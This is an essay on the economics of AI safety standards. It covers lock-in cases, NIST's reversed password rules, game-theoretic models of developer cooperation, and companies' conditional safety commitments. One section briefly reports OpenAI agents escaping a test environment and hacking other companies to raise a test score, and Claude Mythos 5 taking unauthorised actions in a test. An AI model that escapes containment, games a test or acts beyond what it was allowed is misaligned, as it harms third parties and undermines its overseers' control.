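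The 1986 paper adds that announcing a product before it is ready can decide which standard wins. Publishing a draft safety standard could have a similar effect by persuading developers to delay adopting practices that are already available. Waiting would save money if the final standard came soon, but it would prolong the harm if the standard kept being delayed.

These models apply only loosely to a single company's safeguards, which work whether or not its rivals use the same ones. Compatibility matters more for shared test formats, incident reports and auditor training, so the economics of keyboard layouts is more relevant to them.

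### Do the famous cases hold up?

David's article repeated a claim that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had found the rival Dvorak keyboard layout so much faster that retraining typists paid for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. In *Path Dependence* (1998), they report that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who invented the rival layout, supervised the Navy study, and they call the study rigged in the layout's favour.

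The studies they prefer still give Dvorak a small advantage. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011), a defence of David and Arthur, lists estimates of 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. According to Puffert, the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts the advantage at about 10%. Even so, Puffert accepts that retraining everyone would cost more than it was worth.

Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the story that Sony's Betamax video recorder lost to an inferior rival, VHS. Betamax had a two-year head start, but its first cassettes held only an hour, too little for a film or a football game, and buyers switched to VHS because its tapes ran longer. Tests by *Consumer Reports* found no clear difference in picture quality. If anything, the episode is evidence that a market can abandon an early leader quickly.

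Their theoretical objection is that people can foresee lock-in and profit from preventing it. In Arthur's second version, the owner of technology B could sell it below cost to the first adopters and raise the price later. Buyers who expected many others to adopt B could also choose it from the start. Laboratory evidence supports them to some extent, although people in an experiment don't have years of training to discard. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes a 2009 study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, whose experimental markets never stayed stuck on an inferior product.

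Britain's coal wagons are a more convincing case of lock-in than the keyboard. British railways used small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports research by the historian Peter Scott, who estimated that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. Another historian, Van Vleck, argued that small wagons suited customers who wanted small deliveries, but Scott found few such customers. Collieries owned many of the wagons, and rules that had made sense in the mid-nineteenth century required the railways to carry them at fixed rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. The wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised both industries. S was high here largely because regulators had protected the old arrangement.

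Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish mistakes that people could have avoided, given what they knew, from mistakes that became apparent only later. They regard only the avoidable ones as market failures and say that nobody has demonstrated a real example. This distinction matters less to a developer than to an economist, because an unforeseeable mistake still costs K + S, and the two-period rule includes that cost whether or not the market has failed.

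They are also less confident about lock-in outside markets. A firm with a better video recorder can get rich by displacing the old one, but legislators and judges have no exact equivalent of that incentive. Safety practices fall somewhere in between. A company may sell a better testing tool, but nobody owns the idea of dropping a useless rule, so nobody earns much by promoting it.

### The password rules that NIST reversed

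Passwords are a closer parallel to AI safety than keyboards, because organisations don't need to have the same password rules as each other. In December 2003 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to assess how securely their online services identified users, and called on NIST to write technical guidance. In August 2004 NIST announced that it had recently issued this guidance as Special Publication 800-63 (NIST, 2004).

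Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, drafted the agency's eight-page appendix on passwords in 2003. *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) reports that it recommended mixing letters, numbers and special characters, and changing passwords every 90 days. According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, Burr looked for data to base the advice on but found none, and he was under pressure to finish. A news article reposted on the Interesting People mailing list reports that most of his research came from a 1980s white paper.

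Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005) explains that the guidance limited an attacker's chance of guessing a password over its lifetime to one in 1,024 at the lowest level of security and one in 16,384 at the next. Such a limit seems to favour frequent password changes. Suppose a website lets an attacker make 100 guesses a day. Over two years that is 73,000 guesses, so a password kept that long would have to be one of about 1.2 billion equally likely possibilities to meet the stricter limit. If users change their passwords every 90 days, the attacker gets only 9,000 guesses at each, and about 147 million possibilities are enough.

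But the attacker can then attack about eight passwords in turn over the two years. Each is about eight times easier to guess than the single long-lived one, and the chance of guessing at least one is roughly 1 in 2,000. The website meets the limit for each password but exposes the account to more risk.

Forced password changes can help by shutting out a thief who already has the password, but only if the new password is hard to guess from the old one. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested this in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010) by trying to work out users' new passwords from their expired ones, and they often succeeded. Burr later gave the example of people changing "Pa55word!1" to "Pa55word!2", in a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in Slashdot's *The Man Who Wrote the Password Rules Regrets Doing So*. Rules about characters had a similar weakness, because users who had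 to include three digits often added "123" to the end, and attackers programmed their software to expect it.

NIST wrote the document for federal agencies, but the same *Journal* article says that universities and large companies also used it as their guide. Their users and the attacks they faced may have been quite different from those of the agencies.

UK authorities published contrary advice in 2015. NIST's complete rewrite in June 2017 largely followed the same lines, according to the security blog Bentham's Gaze. Burr, by then retired, told the *Journal*, "Much of what I did I now regret." In the new text, NIST wrote that organisations "should not" make users change passwords periodically. It explained that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to replace them soon, so the old practice could reduce security as well as waste time.

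In standards, "should not" is advice and "shall not" is a prohibition, so an organisation could follow the 2017 guideline and still force password changes every 90 days. NIST did not prohibit this until July 2025, in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues, 2025), 21 years after it issued the original guideline.

| Requirement | Position in the 2025 guideline |
|---|---|
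| Minimum length | Kept; at least eight characters even when users also need a second form of proof |
| Mixture of character types | Prohibited |
| Change at fixed intervals | Prohibited |
| Change after evidence of theft | Required |

Length remained the main measure of a password's strength, partly because, as NIST now concedes, it is hard to estimate how random people's own choices of password are. Some websites kept telling users to change their passwords every month or two after NIST had banned the practice.

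Arthur's model can't explain this, because a website gains nothing from having the same rules as other websites. Switching was also technically easy, since an administrator could usually drop the rule by changing a setting. A more likely explanation is that administrators feared blame. An administrator who drops an officially recommended rule shortly before a break-in looks negligent, while one who keeps it can point to the guidance. Meanwhile, users bear nearly all of the inconvenience. S was large for the person who had to make the decision, even though the engineering work was small.

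Agencies needed some rule in 2004, and the research that discredited forced password changes came years later, so the case doesn't prove that NIST should have waited. But NIST could have labelled the advice provisional and arranged to test it. Better evidence had appeared by 2010, yet the official advice stayed in place until 2017.

Another weakness of the two-period example is that B is always positive, when in practice a safeguard can backfire. Forced password changes did so by leading people to choose worse passwords. Suppose a safeguard has an 80% chance of preventing 8 million of harm and a 20% chance of causing an extra 4 million. B is then 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 million, which is below the threshold of 6 million. A developer that left out the chance of backfiring would calculate B as 6.4 million and adopt the safeguard when it should wait.

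### How often does accepted practice prove wrong?

In medicine, *A Decade of Reversal* (2013) is a rare attempt to count how often adopted practices turn out to be wrong. Prasad and colleagues reviewed articles from a leading medical journal and picked out those that tested a practice doctors already used. Roughly 40% of these found that the practice was no better than what it had replaced, or worse.

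That would give a survival probability of 0.6, the same as in the worked example, but the match is a coincidence. Researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, and a prominent journal has reason to prefer surprising results. Suppose researchers test a tenth of all practices and 40% of those fail, while only 10% of the rest would fail if tested. The failure rate across all practices would then be 13%.

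Other differences suggest that AI safety guidance may hold up less well than medical practice. The practices in the medical review were in regular use, and many had some evidence behind them. The AI guidance considered here is still unsettled, and the systems it covers change every few months, while the human body stays much the same. A practice that works on today's models may fail on next year's even if no one made a mistake.

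The medical figure also measures something different from p. A clinical trial tests whether a treatment works, whereas p depends on what a standards committee endorses, and committees sometimes endorse practices that don't work, as the password rules show. Safeguards against rare disasters are much harder to test than treatments, so a low rate of reversal in AI safety could mean that few people had checked.

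The review is still a reason not to set p at 0.95 just because experts agree, since doctors had also agreed, and they had far more data. A developer estimating p for a particular safeguard would do better to ask what evidence supports it, whether anyone has tried to defeat it, and how much of its design depends on the current generation of models.

### What a public promise adds

If a company has publicly promised to use a particular audit design and later replaces it, it has to explain the change to customers, journalists and officials, as well as tell its auditors and rewrite its procedures. Anthropic has had to give such public explanations for outdated rules in its own policy. Some of these people will suspect that the company is weakening its safeguards rather than correcting a mistake, and they can't easily tell which it is doing.

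Suppose the promise raises S from 5 million to 20 million in the base case. The threshold rises from 0.4 × (10 + 5) = 6 million to 0.4 × (10 + 20) = 12 million. With B at 8 million, the company should still adopt the practice, but it shouldn't promise to keep it.

This assumes the company would pay the 20 million and switch if it had guessed wrong. If the better practice were worth only 12 million more than the old one, the company would keep the old one, and the threshold would be 0.4 × (10 + 12) = 8.8 million. B would still be below the threshold, and the promise would have locked the company into the old practice.

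The usual reply is that a promise makes the company do the work. Managers under pressure to release a model can cancel an audit that nobody outside knows about, but cancelling an announced one is embarrassing. Suppose the audits would prevent 16 million of harm if carried out in full, and B is only 8 million because there is an even chance that managers will drop them when a launch runs late. If a promise made the audits certain, B would rise to 16 million. Assuming K is the same in both cases, the company would come out ahead by 16 − 12 = 4 million with the promise and by 8 − 6 = 2 million without it.

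The promise has to add more than 6 million to B, because it adds that much to the expected cost of being wrong, so it isn't enough for B to exceed 12 million. A company that would do the work anyway gains little from promising. One that keeps abandoning its own plans may gain a lot, but it may also be less willing to promise, since it has more to lose by being held to its word.

The cost of a promise also depends on how specific it is. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the eventual standard will endorse the company's audit design, a 30% chance that it will require a different design, and a 10% chance that it will not call for outside audits. A company that has promised only to have outside audits can change the design without breaking its word, so S is 5 million in the second case and 20 million in the third.

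| What the company does | Expected cost of being wrong | Net gain if B is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the design without a promise | 0.4 × 15 = 6 | 2 |
| Promises outside audits of some kind | 0.3 × 15 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Promises this particular design | 0.4 × 30 = 12 | −4 |

The general promise is worth making if it adds at least 1.5 million to B, a quarter of what the specific one needs to add. But the company could more easily satisfy the general promise with a superficial audit, and if it did that, the promise might add nothing to B.

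## Who pays and who gains when one developer moves first?

A company that counts only its own share of the harm may depart from the two-period rule. Suppose half of B would fall on the developer, through lawsuits, lost customers and repairs, and half on people who have no dealings with it. The developer then gains 4 million by acting early, but its expected cost of being wrong is still 6 million. Acting would leave it 2 million worse off, so it waits, even though the total benefit exceeds the cost by 2 million.

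With these numbers, acting early pays only for a company that captures at least three-quarters of the benefit. One large customer could close the gap by paying 2 million extra for an audited model. If nobody will enforce the eventual standard, acting early looks even worse for the company, because it could avoid the 10 million altogether by never adopting anything.

### Safety as a public good

AI safety is partly a public good, which economists define as something nobody can be excluded from and one person can use without leaving less for others. A safeguard that stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon protects people who have never used the model. It also protects rival developers, whose business would suffer if AI caused a disaster. All of them can free ride, which means they gain from someone else's safety spending without sharing the cost.

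Rivals can also free ride on what a company learns. Suppose a trial of one audit design costs 6 million and would teach each of five developers something worth 1 million. The company that runs the trial gets that 1 million plus 4 million in other benefits, which is less than the cost, so each developer waits for another to pay. Yet the trial would be worth 13 million to everyone together, with 5 million from what the developers learn and 8 million from other benefits.

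Some of the benefit may be lost because harm moves to a rival's unguarded model. If 30% of the harm moves this way, B falls from 8 million to 5.6 million, and acting early is no longer worthwhile even for society. This leakage gets worse as rivals catch up. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic said in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched its own Mythos models at cyber exploits.

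Imitation, by contrast, increases the benefit to society of acting early. If moving first creates a 25% chance that a similar rival will adopt the safeguard too and prevent another 8 million of harm, society's expected benefit rises from 8 million to 10 million, but little of that increase goes to the company that moved first.

### Which practices pay for themselves?

The developer's share of the benefit varies a great deal between practices.

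| Practice | What the developer gets | What others get |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | Keeps its most valuable asset | Criminals don't get an unguarded copy |
| Security testing that business customers ask for | Sales | Customers' systems are safer |
| Publishing safety research | Reputation and recruits | Rivals can copy the methods for nothing |
| Strict blocks on biological questions | Less legal risk, but some lost customers | Less risk of an attack |
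| Reporting accidents | Embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits | Rivals can avoid the same mistake |
| Delaying a model | Time to fix it, but lost sales | Less risk for the public, and time for rivals to catch up |

Even a selfish developer would do much of what the first two rows describe. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April 2026. This took people away from products but also protected the company's own models and computers.

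A company may also lose customers over other safeguards. According to Constantin, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in October 2026 that rivals sometimes use the strictness of its biological safeguards as a selling point against it. He also said that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. He thought this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the company's own estimate, given in reply to a critic, but a four-month delay must have cost it some sales.

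Waiting for a standard does the most harm with the safety measures that benefit the developer least, because companies already have reasons to adopt many of the others.

### Three games

A developer's best choice also depends on what its rivals do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition can push companies to invest less in safety than they would all like. Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI at the time. Whether companies can avoid this underinvestment depends on the payoffs, and three sets of payoffs lead to quite different advice.

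The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there are only two developers, and each gets half the benefit when either one adopts the safeguard early. Early adoption costs the adopter 6 and gives each developer 4. In the table, the first number in each pair is the developer's payoff and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival acts | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer acts | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
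| Developer waits | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

A developer is better off by 2 waiting than acting, whatever its rival does. Both therefore wait and get nothing, although each would get 2 if both acted. Promising to act doesn't help unless somebody can enforce the promise, because each developer gains by breaking it.

Now suppose a developer has to pay an extra 3 for insurance if it is the only one without the safeguard. Waiting while the rival acts is then worth 1 instead of 4, which makes this an assurance game.

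| | Rival acts | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer acts | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| Developer waits | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

Each developer now wants to do whatever the other does. If q is the chance that the rival acts, acting is worth 2q − 2(1 − q) on average and waiting is worth q, so a developer should act if q is above two-thirds. Mistrust alone can keep both companies waiting. A credible announcement, or evidence that the rival has already started, may be enough to get both to act.

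Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five things that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in this calculation. They are higher trust (q), a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperative rival, and a worse outcome when nobody cooperates. Changing any one of the four payoffs by 1 in the direction that favors cooperation lowers the required q from two-thirds to a half.

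In a catch-up race, by contrast, the company behind doesn't want a joint slowdown. Suppose each company is choosing whether to pause training, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower continues |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2, −1 | −4, 6 |
| Leader continues | 1, −3 | 0, 0 |

The leader would prefer to pause if the follower did. But the follower does better by continuing whether or not the leader pauses, so assuring it that the leader will pause wouldn't help. It also prefers both continuing (0) to both pausing (−1), because a joint pause would freeze it in second place. The leader could offer the follower something worth 1.5, perhaps access to its technology, and both would then prefer a joint pause to none. The follower would still gain by accepting the offer and continuing, so someone would have to be able to punish it for doing that.

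### Which game are the companies playing?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the best-known description, a prisoner's dilemma in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down, but any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. Slowing alone carries that risk in all three games, so the risk doesn't show which game the companies are in.

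Karnofsky argued in February 2026 that the industry is in a catch-up race rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because he thought some companies not far behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He declined to name them and said this could change. By then he worked at Anthropic and had led the rewrite of its safety policy. He also doubted that a pause would warn others of danger. A developer may be unable to show that its model is safe long before anyone can convincingly show that it is dangerous, and a company that pauses during that period may only seem to be raising a false alarm.

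Some of the companies have since spoken as if they were in an assurance game. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so a pause may have looked less damaging than usual. Such statements are weak evidence in any case, because a company that would never slow down can still improve its reputation by calling for everyone to do so.

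Companies may respond differently to a rival's pause. OpenAI and Anthropic might each match a pause by the other, while a third company would use it to catch up. How long the leaders can pause together depends on how far behind that company is. If it is six months behind, they have several months before it overtakes them, but they have very little time if it is only six weeks behind.

Karnofsky's claim is also about pauses, which delay a developer more than most safety measures do. It applies much less to an outside audit that takes a few people a few weeks, because a rival can't gain much ground from that. Even in a catch-up race, a developer can adopt safeguards that take little time or staff, even if its rivals don't.

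### The race to the top

Amodei believes a company that moves first can get its rivals to follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which competitors copy good practices to win recruits, customers and favourable coverage. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

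This lowers the payoff for the company without the practice. With the numbers above, a reduction of more than 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Skilled researchers are scarce enough to make that plausible.

The evidence is thin, however. Amodei doesn't say how many recruits mentioned a practice or which practices the other companies then adopted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices. Rivals may therefore overestimate how much such practices matter to recruits. That mistake could still produce good results for a time, but the effect would fade if rivals found that copying a practice didn't bring them more staff.

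Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic competes on safety and capabilities at the same time. Amodei says that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If the practices that spread are far from sufficient, as Mowshowitz thinks, they hardly justify speeding up the field. Amodei replies that a company can still have some influence without leading, but this also weakens the argument that Anthropic must stay in front.

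Karnofsky and Amodei both draw on what they have seen inside Anthropic, and neither names the rivals he means. Their claims are compatible, because companies that would never match a pause can still copy a practice that requires little sacrifice and impresses recruits. Customers are a less reliable source of pressure, since some prefer looser biological safeguards while others pay for security.

### Responsible Care and the nuclear operators

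Other industries have tried to raise standards by voluntary agreement. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies feared for their whole industry's reputation. Their trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. In the programme's early years, members faced no real penalty for ignoring the codes.

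In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program. They used US government records of toxic emissions to compare members' plants with those of other chemical companies, allowing for size and type of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and after joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

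The comparison doesn't prove that the programme made any company worse, because companies chose whether to join and may have differed in unrecorded ways. Non-members may also have copied the codes, which would hide some of the benefit. But a later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), which used statistical methods to account for that choice, found that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%. A likely explanation is free riding, since every member gained from the programme's good name even if it did nothing.

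After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff to inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The chief executives of the other operators learn the grade, and the industry's insurer considers it when setting premiums. Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO is called *Hostages of Each Other* because operators believed that one more serious accident anywhere could close all their plants.

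Even INPO needed the government's help. According to Rees, it criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe report on the company's management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

AI companies share some of the nuclear operators' fear that one firm's accident will hurt everyone. But most nuclear operators at that time were local monopolies, so they could share their methods and admit their failings without losing customers to one another. An AI company that did the same would help its direct competitors. An AI version of INPO would therefore probably need stronger penalties than the original, or a government more willing to step in.

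### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The commitments covered security testing before release, sharing information on risks, protecting model weights, letting outsiders report flaws, marking AI-generated content, publishing models' limits, researching risks to society, and using AI on major social problems.

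Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using what the companies had made public. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Scores for the promise to protect model weights averaged 17%, with 11 companies getting zero.

Protecting weights is among the practices that pay for themselves, and the 17% score is poor evidence that companies left their weights unprotected, because the study measured disclosure. A company that guards its weights carefully but says nothing about it gets zero, and it may have good reason not to tell thieves about its defences. A low score would be much stronger evidence that companies had not kept a promise to publish a model's limits, since disclosure is the practice itself.

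The differences between companies suggest that when a joint promise carries no penalties, each signatory does roughly what it would have done anyway. The study can't confirm this, because nobody knows what the companies would have disclosed without the promises. Customers and governments also can't distinguish a company that kept a promise without publicizing it from one that ignored it.

### The pauses of summer 2026

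On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. Axios reported that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, were still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued.

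OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model, Astra. On 7 August it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, at most five weeks after its 7 August statement.

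Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed its own pause. Nolan writes that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

These pauses are weak evidence that companies will bear costs for the public's sake. Each company stopped after discovering that its models were out of control, and it needed to find the fault for its own protection. The pauses also don't show that either company was matching the other, since each had its own incident to explain its pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called them a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify.

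### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

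The letter had 1,224 signatures at first, and Willison, a technology blogger, later reported 1,324. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives an early count by company, with staff totals from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the only conspicuous absence. That fits Karnofsky's suspicion that some companies don't want a joint slowdown, though xAI signed the White House accord two months later.

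The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies worry about the pace. It is weaker evidence of what the companies would do, because signing required no sacrifice and the request was to the government. Nolan reports that some in the industry credited the letter with the summer's pauses. It probably did not cause OpenAI's, since Altman had already discussed that pause on a podcast by the time Mowshowitz wrote about the letter the day after it came out.

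### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour fits human intentions. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

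This makes the delay better evidence of a willingness to move first than the summer pauses were. Anthropic could also afford the delay more easily than most developers. It had joined the stock market 11 days earlier and raised $81 billion, as Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build a better one.

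The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of both steps. It estimated that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The postponement is short mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can start the postponed run with better methods.

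The group expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. These are also medians. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants governments to consider, the group estimates a delay of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. That calculation generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's experiment covers only models that advance the frontier, and the company may end it at any time, so the experiment's real effect could be well below the estimate.

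Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, losing six weeks would halve it. But if research has continued almost as before, the company has probably lost less than six weeks of its lead, and the public has gained less safety. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as in the previous year. At that speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still do as much in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to do in 92.

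No rival had announced a matching delay by early December. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. In an assurance game, this proposal could be a useful first move, but OpenAI gives up nothing until it applies the standards to itself.

### Promises that depend on rivals

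A developer that fears being the only one to act can make its promise conditional. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does this in an appendix on competitors. Two of the appendix's three clauses apply to "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress by automating research.

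Under one of these clauses, Anthropic will delay development and release if it has such a model, or is about to, and clearly no competitor will have one soon. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but Anthropic may end it earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This addresses the catch-up race by limiting the delay to the time that the lead provides.

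The other promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have such models, or are close to having them, can make that argument themselves. Anthropic will then match or exceed their safeguards, and will delay until it can do so. A player in an assurance game would make the same promise, to act if the others do.

The remaining clause also applies to less capable models. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but doesn't have to delay anything. This makes the race to the top a written rule for cases where Anthropic is following a competitor.

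The word "all" makes the matching clause hard to trigger. If four competitors are close to the front and each has an independent 80% chance of giving strong evidence of safety, the chance that all four do so is about 41%. One careless or secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and the November delay is an example, since none of the clauses appears to have required it.

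The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly disclose the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

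The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend some measures to the whole industry, because the measures do little for society unless every relevant company adopts them. The framework says that Google's own adoption may depend on whether other companies adopt them too.

| Company | What rivals do | How the company may or must respond |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None is close to a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue that the risk is contained, while its lead lasts |
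| Anthropic | All those at the front show that the risk is contained | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| Anthropic | One adopts a better safeguard that is no dearer to copy | Make a serious effort to match it, without having to delay |
| OpenAI | One releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May relax its requirements, on conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Others don't adopt similar protections | May not adopt some measures itself |

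The leakage example partly supports OpenAI's clause. If would-be attackers can already use an unguarded rival, a safeguard on OpenAI's model prevents less harm and may no longer be worthwhile. But a company under commercial pressure will be quick to conclude that a rival's safeguards are worse than its own. If two companies have such clauses and each misjudges the other, both can relax their safeguards in turn. OpenAI's clause requires it to announce an adjustment, which gives outsiders a chance to dispute it. Anthropic's matching clause carries the opposite risk, that the company will never find the evidence strong enough to require action.

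## Do early adopters improve later standards or distort them?

A company that adopts a practice early can change p, the chance that the eventual standard endorses that practice. The two-period rule leaves this out because it treats p as something a developer can only estimate. A committee writing a standard for outside audits will look at the audits companies have already had, and those companies will probably send people to the committee.

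If acting early raises p from 0.6 to 0.8, the base-case threshold falls from 6 million to 3 million (0.2 × 15 million). A developer that captures only half of B, or 4 million, should then act early instead of waiting. Influence over the standard can therefore offset some of the benefit that the first mover gives away.

By the same arithmetic, a company gains from promoting its own practice whether or not it is the best one. Every 0.1 added to p saves the company 1.5 million on average, so it should be willing to spend up to 3 million on lobbyists and committee staff who could raise p from 0.6 to 0.8. Suppose the rival design would prevent 2 million more in harm each year for ten years. The lobbying then adds 0.2 × 20 = 4 million in expected harm to the public and saves the company 3 million. If the company has made a public promise that raises S to 20 million, every 0.1 is worth 3 million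 to it, so the companies with the most to lose from a change of practice have the strongest reason to join the committee.

### How an early practice reaches the standard

An early adopter can show that a practice is possible and affordable. *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), by the economist Thomas Lyon in *Regulation*, gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production by 1999. New evidence of damage appeared in March 1988, and DuPont, the largest producer, volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999. By June 1990 governments had tightened the protocol to require a complete phase-out by 2000, and many people gave DuPont's offer much of the credit. Officials could reason that if one company could give up CFCs voluntarily, the others could do so at a modest cost.

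DuPont also profited. Its patents on CFCs had expired, margins were low, and it was well ahead in developing substitutes, so a ban moved customers from a cheap commodity to products where DuPont led. Lyon thinks the environmental benefits probably outweighed any loss of competition, but sees no guarantee that this holds in general. Learning what a practice costs helps a regulator make better decisions if it weighs everyone's interests evenly, but a regulator that mainly wants to help a domestic company can use the same information to write a rule that hurts competitors and achieves little else.

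A demonstration may have no effect without a regulator. Lyon reports that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, helped Dow Chemical cut toxic emissions from a Michigan plant by 37% while saving $5.6 million a year. The council then invited 65 other firms to run similar projects, and none accepted.

Early adopters can also supply the text of later standards. A committee of volunteers saves months by starting from an existing document. Anyone who wants to change a passage then has to argue for the change, and passages that nobody thinks about stay in. Legislators can also borrow text this way, and some have borrowed from AI companies' safety frameworks.

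The people who know most about a new practice usually work for the companies that use it, so a standards committee needs them. But they also know what their employer has already paid for, and other members may find it hard to tell whether an objection comes from experience or self-interest.

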